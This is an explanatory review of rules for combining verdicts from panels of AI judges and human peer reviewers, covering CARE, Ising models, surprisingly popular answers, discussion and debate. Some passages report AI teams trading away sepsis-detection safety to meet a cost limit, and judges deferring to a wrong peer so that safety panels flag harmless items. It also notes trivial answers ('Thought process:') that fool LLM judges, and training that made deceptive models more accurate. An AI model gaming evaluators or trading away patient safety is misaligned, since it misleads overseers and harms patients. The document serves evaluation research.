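CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, tries to learn this from the scores alone. It assumes that each judge's score depends on the true quality of the item, on one or more hidden factors such as length or style, and on the judge's individual error. In its version for numerical scores, CARE

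1. measures how each pair of judges' scores is related once the other judges' scores are taken into account;
2. splits these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once;
3. picks the hidden factor that represents quality, which by default is the strongest one;
4. weights the judges by how strongly they respond to that factor.

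The old problem returns in step 3, because scores can show that there are two hidden factors but not which of them is quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will label length as quality and rank the answers by it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items, which is an answer key, as a safeguard.

Their mathematical guarantee for scores also requires the two patterns of influence to be orthogonal or nearly so. If better quality raises every judge's score, the distorting factor must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A preference for long answers that all the judges share equally would violate this condition, and that is the kind of error a panel most needs to remove.

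Across six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had a lower average error than every rival rule. The advertised error reduction of up to 26.8% is the best case against a majority vote. The figures for each dataset give an average reduction of about 18% against a majority vote and 15% against a plain average. Against the best rival rule on each dataset, the reduction ranges from 3% to 25%. One dataset consists of peer reviews from ICLR 2024. There, a hidden factor that CARE set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the text.

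CARE was the most accurate rule on five of six sets of yes-or-no or paired verdicts, counting whichever of its two versions did better on each set. The versions could differ a lot. On one set of paired answers, the version designed for categories was right 69.5% of the time, while the version for scores was right only 54.3% of the time, less often than a majority vote (62.6%).

Zhao and colleagues also tested a weakness that many judges share: they can mark an answer as correct when it contains only a semicolon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of such answers, depending on which of six tricks was used. CARE accepted none for two of the tricks and 37% to 50% for the other four.

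Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between judges with an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. It assigns each pair of judges a number that raises or lowers the chance that both vote "yes". If these numbers are the same whatever the correct verdict is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the correct verdict. Suppose harmless comments split a panel about 70 to 30, while toxic ones make nearly everyone agree, usually on "toxic" but occasionally on "harmless". A near-unanimous "harmless" is then a sign that the comment is toxic, but a vote count would label it harmless no matter how many judges joined the panel.

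With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the more flexible Ising model beat an accuracy-weighted vote on all three tasks:

| | Majority vote | Accuracy-weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are the largest consistent gains for any rule here that uses only verdicts. The model learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items, so it suits large evaluations better than small ones. Like the main tests of CARE, this test compares combining rules only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the best of the six judges would have done as well alone.

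### What peer review does instead

Conferences mostly start from the average score, which has the limits already described, and let an area chair depart from it after reading the reviews. If one reviewer finds a broken proof that two others missed, the two would win a vote, but a chair can check the proof.

This assumes that the chair can tell which reviewer is right, but the chair can also be wrong and may share the reviewers' tastes. Chairs don't seem to make decisions much more consistent, since noise in the scores can explain nearly all the split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021. That is weak evidence of whether the chairs made decisions more accurate.

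Yang and colleagues built something like an area chair for AI agents that solve problems together. Their method lines up the agents' reasoning, finds the steps where it diverges, and has a model compare the arguments at those points. On maths and general knowledge questions, its accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote. A model that judged the agents' full answers did no better than the vote, so the gain came from the focus on the disputed steps or from training. The team trained the comparing model on cases with known correct answers, partly to stop it from siding with the majority. The agents were also small models, and arithmetic is easier to check than the importance of a paper.

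Another rule from peer review research deals with how reviewers weigh criteria. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) addresses a familiar case in which a few reviewers reject a highly novel paper because they care more about extensive experiments, although the community as a whole would have welcomed it. The paper proposes learning how the whole community turns scores on criteria into an overall recommendation, then applying that mapping to every reviewer's scores.

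In the procedure from *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), each reviewer scores a paper on several criteria and gives an overall recommendation. The method looks for one function from criteria scores to recommendations that fits all the reviewers as closely as possible, with the condition that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the recommendation. Two numbers define how fit is measured: *p* determines how the method adds up one reviewer's misfits across papers, and *q* how it adds up the totals across reviewers. A large *p* puts more emphasis on a reviewer's biggest misfits, and a large *q* on the reviewers whom the function fits worst. With both set to 1, the method minimises the total absolute misfit. Without an answer key to test the values against, Noothigattu and colleagues choose them by asking which give the method desirable properties. They applied the method to reviews from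 IJCAI 2017, an AI conference.

Suppose three reviewers all give a paper 9 for novelty and 4 for experiments, but recommend a 3, a 4 and an 8. Their recommendations average 5. If the community usually gives such papers a 7, the learned rule replaces all three recommendations with a 7.

The learned function removes the individual error that comes from reviewers' private priorities, but it leaves mistakes in the criteria scores. It also preserves any taste the community shares, because it learns that taste. The method would be easy to run with AI judges, since each judge can score every item on every criterion. But if all the models give too much weight to polished writing, the learned function will too.

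### The rules on the same verdicts

Kohli compared several rules for combining verdicts on the nine-model panel that was worth about two independent judges. Kohli used an answer key to set the accuracy weights and correlation weights, then tested them on separate items. Kohli ran Dawid-Skene without an answer key.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
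| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli classifies correlation weights as unstable because they closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. The best result from a stable rule was Dawid-Skene's on AlphaNLI, where it closed 11% of the gap. The best single judge beat every rule on three of the four datasets.

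Weighting the judges by accuracy changed almost nothing because they were all similarly accurate. On MNLI, the best judge was right 71.8% of the time and the worst 64.4%. Even under the logarithmic formula, the best judge would get only 1.6 times the weight of the worst, so any sizeable majority would still win.

Removing judges helped more than reweighting them. Six of the nine removals improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, although the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.6. A tester would need an answer key to know which judges to remove.

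Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not the rule, and that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth 2.2. The data support this for the rules in the table, but it is too strong as a general claim. The effective number of votes describes a panel with equal weights, and the example of the two judges who favour long answers shows that a rule can sometimes subtract an error that averaging would keep. Kohli expects methods like CARE to run into the same limit but tested neither them nor an Ising model.

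### Better than which judge?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which made panels of AI judges popular, compared a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge on six datasets. The panel did better, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less of the bias that arises when a model judges its own family's work.

Later studies seem to contradict the earlier ones. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models check whether answers to maths, science and general questions were correct. They formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges and had each panel vote. The panels were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. The best panel's lead of 0.06 percentage points is about half the standard error, and it came from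 picking the best of ten panels. Three judges of this quality would have reached about 97% if their errors were independent. All five judges came from two model families, which probably made shared errors more likely.

The gap was wider on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option.

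At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' inference that the models collectively know the answers. They also infer that no rule can recover those answers without an answer key, but the study tried only the majority vote.

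The result was similar for medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote by 12 models was right 88.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 88.3% of the time and cost about a tenth as much. Even the best possible committee, picked with hindsight, reached only 89.4%.

These findings are compatible, because the studies compared their panels with different judges. Verga and colleagues compared theirs with the kind of large model, such as GPT-4, that most evaluations used by default. Kohli describes this model as the average judge. The later studies used the judge that turned out to be the best on the test itself, which is much harder to beat. Their panels also beat an average judge. The 15 models in the Colombian study were right 74.6% of the time on average, almost ten percentage points less often than their majority vote, and the vote beat 11 of them. Kohli's panel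 likewise beat its average member on MNLI.

A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard when there is no answer key, but someone who has an answer key can do better by testing whether the panel helps. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends comparing the best single model with the combined verdict on a set of labelled items, and combining verdicts only if doing so improves the result.

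The answer key needn't be large if the judges' accuracies differ enough to matter. Suppose one judge is right 84% of the time and another 78%, and their errors correlate at 0.35. With about 220 labelled items, the difference between them will exceed two standard errors. Telling an 84% judge from an 83% judge would take about 7,000 items, but picking the wrong one would lower accuracy by only one percentage point.

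## Does it help to ask judges what the other judges will say?

Each judge on a panel can give a verdict and also predict how the other judges will vote. In theory, comparing the votes with the predictions lets a well-informed minority overrule a mistaken majority, and this has worked with people. Results with AI judges are mixed. The judges predict one another's answers fairly well, but when most of them make the same mistake, there is rarely a well-informed minority to correct it.

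### The surprisingly popular answer

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is, because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know the right answer expect to be outvoted, while those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no" gets more votes than people predict. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

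They illustrate the rule with a model of two questions. The second asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
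| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The judges' predictions of what the others will say differ between the questions, so a rule that also uses them can tell the two apart.

The rule works because an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. In the Philadelphia model, 95% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but it isn't, and 67% vote yes. Nobody is certain which is true, so every prediction falls between 67% and 95%, and the actual yes vote is at the bottom of that range. The actual vote for the right answer is always at the top of its range, so the average prediction is too low.

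The proof assumes a question with two answers and an unlimited number of judges, some of whom vote for the wrong answer. Judges must know how the votes would split if each answer were right, and combine this correctly with their own evidence. Once the right answer is fixed, one judge's private evidence must not depend on another's. The rule can work even when the majority is wrong, but it picks whichever answer the judges' combined evidence supports, so it fails if that evidence is misleading.

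Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. The rule still works if judges predict the vote only for the answer they believe. If they all predict an even split, the rule becomes a majority vote.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 14% for trivia and 48% for state capitals, but the capitals questions always named the state's largest city, and majorities tend to get such questions wrong. Each question had at least 12 judges, more than most AI panels have.

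For the art prices, the surprisingly popular rule removed an error the dealers shared. Dealers know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so each leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per dealer. For a $100,000 work, a typical professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

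### A version for peer review

A conference has to rank papers, and two papers can both have "accept" as the surprisingly popular verdict. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, therefore turn the surprise into a score. Each reviewer votes to accept or reject and predicts the chance that another reviewer of the paper votes to accept. Let *v* be the share of accept votes, *a* the average prediction from reviewers who voted to accept, and *r* the average prediction from those who voted to reject. Then

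expected share *e* = *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

score = (*v* − *e*) / √(*e*(1 − *e*)(*a* − *r*))

The expected share is the acceptance rate that makes the two predictions consistent with each other, since *e* = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*r*. (The paper's binary formula has *a* in the numerator of *e*, apparently a misprint, because its general formula gives *r*.)

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept votes, *v* | 60% | 40% |
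| Prediction of accept voters, *a* | 80% | 50% |
| Prediction of reject voters, *r* | 60% | 20% |
| Expected share, *e* | 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% | 0.2 / 0.7 = 29% |
| *v* − *e* | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Divisor | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Score | −0.77 | +0.46 |

Paper 2 ranks higher despite having fewer accept votes, because it did better than its reviewers expected and Paper 1 did worse.

The square of the divisor is the covariance between two reviewers' votes, which in this model equals the variance of the acceptance share among papers of the same kind. The score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which a paper is above the average for its kind.

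This explains Lu and Kong's main result, that a certain kind of shared noise leaves the score unchanged. Suppose some reviewers vote on a "cheap signal", such as the length of a proof, instead of the content. Their votes shift and compress the acceptance shares of all papers with that signal, but each paper's share stays the same number of standard deviations from the group's average.

For example, suppose careful reviewers would accept papers at an average rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of Paper A's reviewers accept it only because its proof is long, and half of Paper B's reviewers reject it only because its proof is short.

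| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of careful reviewers who would accept | 80% | 90% |
| Actual share of accept votes | 90% | 45% |
| Average for papers with such a proof | 75% | 25% |
| Standard deviation for such papers | 10 points | 10 points |
| Score | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A gets far more votes, but B correctly gets the higher score. This works only if reviewers know that proof length sways their colleagues and account for it in their predictions. If they predict as they would for any other paper, A scores (90 − 50) / 20 = 2.0 and B scores (45 − 50) / 20 = −0.25, so the bias stays.

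The score also can't remove a taste that careful reviewers share, because Lu and Kong define quality as the share of careful reviewers who would accept the paper. And if papers with long proofs are better on average, grading them only against each other takes away credit they deserve. Lu and Kong acknowledge that superficial signals may go along with quality, but note that authors can easily manipulate them.

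Small panels cause another problem because they are more likely to be unanimous. A unanimous panel has no dissenters to supply one of the two predictions, so Lu and Kong give unanimously accepted papers the highest possible score and unanimously rejected ones the lowest. Three reviewers of Paper A would all accept it 73% of the time. The correction is least available when the shared bias is strongest, because reviewers are then most likely to agree.

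Lu and Kong tested the score in simulations where three or five reviewers judged each of two papers. In every setting, the score picked the better paper at least as often as the share of accept votes did, and it helped most with five reviewers and opposite biases. But the simulated reviewers made ideal predictions, so the results don't show whether real reviewers could predict that well.

Errors in the predictions can change a paper's score a lot. If Paper 1's accept voters had predicted 65% instead of 80%, its score would have risen from −0.77 to −0.29. Reviewers who want a paper accepted could therefore raise its score by predicting fewer accept votes than they expect. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the "Bayesian truth serum", a payment rule that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers.

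### Asking AI models for predictions

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and had them predict what percentage of language models would say yes. No combining rule reliably beat a single answer. On 100 factual questions, they also applied the surprisingly popular rule to each model's 25 answers separately. Its accuracy differed from that of a majority vote by −1.1 to +2.2 points, well within sampling error. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as guessing.

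The paper gives two results for 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, that seem contradictory but can both be true. The main text reports that the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, while an appendix describes large gains from choosing the surprisingly popular answer. That answer was then right on 20% of the questions, or 7 of 35, which is still a large gain if the 5.7% accuracy mentioned elsewhere in the paper (2 of 35) is the majority vote's. The test's makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so a majority of models was bound to do badly.

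The closest test to AI review is Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, in which four models judged 871 code review items. The surprisingly popular rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The reported p-value of 0.0078 is exactly what would result if the two rules differed in correctness on just eight items and the majority vote was right on all eight. So the predictions seem to have changed very few verdicts, and for the worse. But all the variants Liu tested lowered the expected calibration error, by 21% to 32%, which Liu attributes to their making overconfident verdicts less extreme.

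Researchers have also begun to use related methods in training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that rewarding answers without an answer key, based on how they relate to other models' answers, made deceptive models more accurate. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum and warns that the serum's signal weakens when respondents give the same answer for different reasons. Judges often do this, as when one rejects a paper for its proof and another for its experiments.

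### Estimating predictions from past verdicts

Testers can calculate the predictions instead of asking judges for them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from how often each model gave a certain answer when another model gave the same or a different one. This requires the models' answers to many questions, but no answer key.

The surprisingly popular rule can backfire when judges are competent and independent. Suppose two judges are always right and two toss a coin. On a quarter of the items, both coin-tossers give the wrong answer. The rule then picks that wrong answer, because the coin-tossers' agreement is surprising while the good judges' agreement is expected. The rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

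Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, which calculates the predictions as if each judge had given a different answer from the one it gave. This gives more support to judges who usually agree, and the rule is always right in the example. They tested both rules on 16 panels of four models. The tasks were picking the better of two chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), answering exam questions (MMLU) and predicting whether women in an Indian health programme would listen to the next message (ARMMAN).

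| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels where the original rule beat a majority vote | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in accuracy, original rule | +1.5 points | −2.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Panels where the inverse rule beat a majority vote | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Average change in accuracy, inverse rule | +1.6 points | +1.1 points | +2.6 points |

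The original rule did well on UltraFeedback, the only one of the three tasks that involves judging other models' work. But that dataset's labels come from GPT-4, so they may contain errors that the panels share.

The inverse rule can also fail, because judges can agree often without being competent. In the earlier example, A and B always vote alike, and C is more accurate. When C disagrees with them, the original rule gives a tie, as if A and B had one vote between them. The inverse rule sides with A and B, as do majority vote and Dawid-Skene. Which rule is better depends on whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

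Ai and colleagues got their best results by estimating each model's accuracy from these patterns of agreement and weighting its votes accordingly. This may sometimes amount to picking one judge. On ARMMAN, one version of the method scored exactly 84.30% with four panels that shared only GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, which suggests it was simply repeating Phi-4's answers.

### Does any AI judge know better?

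The surprisingly popular rule needs two things from AI judges, and the ability to predict each other is the easier one to find. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that models' predictions of the votes tracked the actual votes closely, and much more closely than the models' confidence tracked their accuracy.

Judges have a limited ability to predict each other's answers. A model can't have learned from its training data how strict a later model is, and strictness can change a lot from one version to the next. Discussion can also mislead judges about each other. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a policy, but after a group discussion the dissenters estimated that share at only 42% to 66% on average, depending on the model. Testers should therefore collect any predictions before the judges talk.

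It is harder to find a minority of models that has the right answer and predicts that the others will miss it. A model with knowledge the others lack should be unusually good at predicting when its own answers are right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared asking one model for its confidence 20 times with asking many models for theirs once each. In every case but one, the average across models better predicted whether the first model was right, and in the exception the two were nearly equal. Models' confidence therefore seems to reflect a shared estimate of which questions are hard more than knowledge specific to one model.

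Ai and colleagues found that little accuracy could be recovered on hard questions when judges made the same mistakes. They selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of their four strongest models had chosen the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of these questions, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the accuracy weights on 24.8%.

If every judge makes the same mistake, none of these rules can help, because a unanimous answer always wins. They would not correct the items to which all nine of Kohli's models gave the same wrong label. A human judge might supply the missing knowledge, but none of these studies added one to an AI panel.

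Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement instead as a warning sign that a question needs a search for evidence or a human check. That makes sense for questions chosen to fool models, like those in Humanity's Last Exam. On more ordinary tasks, it could lead people to check the wrong items, since Kohli's panel was right far more often when its members agreed than when they didn't.

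## Do judges decide better after discussion?

Judges who discuss an item usually agree more with each other afterward, but not much more with what a separate panel would decide. In recent tests, AI judges improved little after discussion, and some became less accurate. Discussion is more useful when one participant knows something that the others don't know but can check.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

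Beygelzimer and colleagues found that discussion at NeurIPS 2021 barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which rose from 0.575 to 0.586. By the Spearman-Brown formula, adding about a seventh of a reviewer to a committee of three would produce the same improvement. The gain is also uncertain, because a correlation from 882 papers has a standard error of about 0.02.

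Studies of grant panels found the same thing. In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels review the same 65 medical proposals. The kappa between the panels' scores was 0.23, whether each panel scored after discussion or its reviewers' separate scores were averaged. In 2017, Pier and colleagues compared four panels of experienced NIH reviewers who scored the same applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another.

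*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result from Hofer and colleagues (2000), who studied doctors' reviews of the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before.

We learn little from agreement within a pair. Suppose quality has variance 1, each reviewer's error has variance 2, and each pair talks until both members give the same score. They could reach agreement in several ways.

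| How the pair reaches agreement | Correlation within a pair | Correlation between reviewers from different pairs | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| One reviewer, chosen at random, gives way | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Both move to the midpoint | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The reviewer who is further from the truth gives way | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

In the last three rows, the members of a pair agree perfectly whether or not discussion improved their score, so agreement between pairs is more informative. Hofer's result looks most like the second row, because it showed no increase in agreement between separate pairs. Even splitting the difference should have produced one, though the study may have been too small to detect it.

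The third row is the baseline for judging whether discussion helps, because a conference can average two scores without any discussion. Agreement between panels doesn't prove accuracy, because every panel could accept the same mistaken argument.

Modest convergence in reviewers' scores would be enough to explain why reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014 seemed more reliable than the agreement between committees implied. If three reviewers each move their scores a quarter of the way towards their average, the apparent reliability of a single review rises from 0.29 to 0.50, but the average doesn't change. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of another conference in which reviewers tended to move towards the mean of the initial scores.

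### Do reviewers follow whoever speaks first?

One possible cause of this convergence is herding, in which people follow others instead of relying on their own information. Stelmakh and colleagues tested for it at ICML in 2020, using borderline papers on which reviewers had disagreed. For one group of papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other group, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers in each group so that only the order would differ.

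The trial found no evidence that the conference accepted more papers from the first group, as it would have if reviewers followed the first speaker. This is reassuring for conferences, where area chairs start discussions however they like. But these reviewers had already written their own reviews, so the result may not apply to judges who see another judge's verdict before forming their own.

Conference reviewers also often say little in discussions, which limits how many errors discussion can correct. Stelmakh and colleagues note that at NeurIPS 2016, reviewers posted a message in the discussion for only 30% of the papers assigned to them.

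Area chairs read the reviews and the discussion before writing their own assessment, but in one study their criticisms did only about as well as the reviewers' on two checks. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares both groups' criticisms with those from a second committee that read the same paper. About 34.3% of reviewers' claims and 35.3% of area chairs' claims matched something in the other committee's reviews. On 101 papers, the AI model Grok 4.5 also checked the claims against the paper's text. Among claims with a clear verdict, it found evidence against 34.2% of the reviewers' and 34.3% of the area chairs'.

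Those last two figures are probably too high, because the model checked the final versions of the papers, and authors may have fixed some problems after reviewers pointed them out. This should affect the figures for reviewers and chairs about equally, so there is still no sign that chairs filter out mistaken criticisms.

### AI panels from review to decision

Wei and colleagues took AI reviewers through the whole conference process, from separate reviews through rebuttal and discussion to an area chair's decision, and compared them with the people who had handled the same submissions at each stage. The models' errors were already correlated in the separate reviews. In the later stages their scores moved together, and their shared errors persisted to the end. According to Newsroom America, reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

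For the final decision, the team gave nine AI models either the AI reviews or the original human reviews. All nine models contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions with AI reviews and 5.8% with human reviews. In one case, with the AI reviews, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority rejected it when given the human reviews.

The 11.2% is not an error rate, because a second human committee would also have reversed many of the conference's decisions, and some of those decisions were wrong. The comparison also favours the human reviews, because the conference's own area chairs had relied on them. Still, the same nine models reached different verdicts depending on which reviews they read, so adding an AI area chair is unlikely to make up for what the reviews leave out.

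Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Asking for both is important because a remedy can make judges look more independent just by making them noisier. In the earlier panel of eight AI judges, each judge's error had a shared part with variance 0.8 and an individual part with variance 1.2. Suppose telling the judges to disagree adds random noise with variance 2 to each score.

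| | Before | After adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The effective number of judges rises by more than half, but the panel becomes less accurate. The formula compares the panel with independent judges who are each as noisy as its members, so the effective number doesn't show that every member has got worse. A remedy for conformity has to bring in information that the judges were ignoring, and telling them to be independent may not do that.

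### How a wrong verdict spreads

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) measured how easily one mistaken message can mislead a panel. Six open-weight models first judged alone on items from six safety datasets, then judged the same items with a peer that either sent the wrong verdict or sent no message. The wrong verdict raised the share of harmless items flagged by the average model from 56.5% with the silent peer to 87.5%. The share flagged by majority vote rose from 43.0% to 100%.

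Most of the judges were now wrong because they had all read the same message, so the panel could no longer outvote the error, and voting made wrong flags more common. If six judges each wrongly flag 87.5% of harmless items, at least four of them will flag a harmless item 97% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

This is a worst case, since the peer was always wrong. In a real discussion, a competent judge would more often share a correct verdict. The effect was mostly limited to false alarms, and the models already flagged more than half of the harmless items on their own. The experiment shows that these models defer to a peer's warning, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary discussion would make them less accurate.

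Laddha and colleagues also had their small models debate whether an answer was correct. Three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority verdict stood. No group did better than its strongest member working alone.

| Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy of the strongest member alone |
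|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
| Best mix of different models | 84.52% | 87.81% |

Comparing the mixed panel with its strongest member is a demanding test of debate, because a simple vote among the same models might also have lost to that member. The comparison is fair for panels made of copies of the same model, where debate lowered performance by about 0.7 percentage points and used several times as much computation.

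Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can persuade a correct one to change its answer. The judges also had no new evidence to offer each other, because each already had the question, the student's reasoning and a reference answer.

### When discussion helps

Discussion should do better than a majority vote when a problem is hard to find but easy to confirm. If three independent reviewers each have a 32% chance of noticing a broken proof, a majority will notice it only 24% of the time. But if any reviewer who spots the flaw can show the others where the proof fails, the panel will catch it 69% of the time.

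This works only if the others check the claim. Suppose each reviewer also has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist. A majority vote would accept a false report about 3% of the time, if all the false reports concerned the same supposed flaw. A panel that believes every report would accept at least one false report 27% of the time. Discussion can keep most of the gain without the false alarms when reviewers disagree about a specific step in a proof, but it helps much less when they disagree about whether a result is important.

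Checking specific steps may also be why Yang and colleagues' method for AI agents beat a majority vote.

Debate can also help a judge who lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

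Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A panel of AI reviewers reading the same paper is closer to the second case. The judge in these studies also doesn't take part in the debate, so nobody has to reach a consensus.

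Laddha and colleagues cite ChatEval, a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, as a case where debate improved open-ended judgments. The models compared chatbot answers to 80 questions. With debate, ChatGPT agreed with people on five more questions and GPT-4 on two more. Those gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. They also depended on giving the debaters different roles, which suggests that discussion between identical judges adds little.

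### Giving someone responsibility for checking

Even when judges can talk, each may assume that another is checking for problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines this in AI teams that build software and write consulting proposals. These teams aren't panels of judges, but they are relevant because several copies of a model share responsibility for noticing a fault.

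In one task, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program would have cost about $1,445 per patient at that detection rate, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

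Teams built with Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 points lower on safety than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the teams:

- a group chat for all nine agents;
- reviews by separate reviewers, by other coders or by the manager, with or without instructions to focus on safety;
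- a safety lead, one coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it;
- a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

None of the review arrangements reliably closed the gap. The table gives estimates across models for the other changes. The right-hand column shows how much of each gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it.

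| | Gain in safety score over an ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |

The gain from group chat could be chance. The safety lead seems to have helped mainly because someone tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found, while the document made agents more cautious but didn't make them test more. The lead alone gave inconsistent results on two of the five models, and combining the lead with the document was the most reliable. The combination also did best in a second task, building a news recommender, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In that task, differences in testing and fixing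 explained the gap less well.

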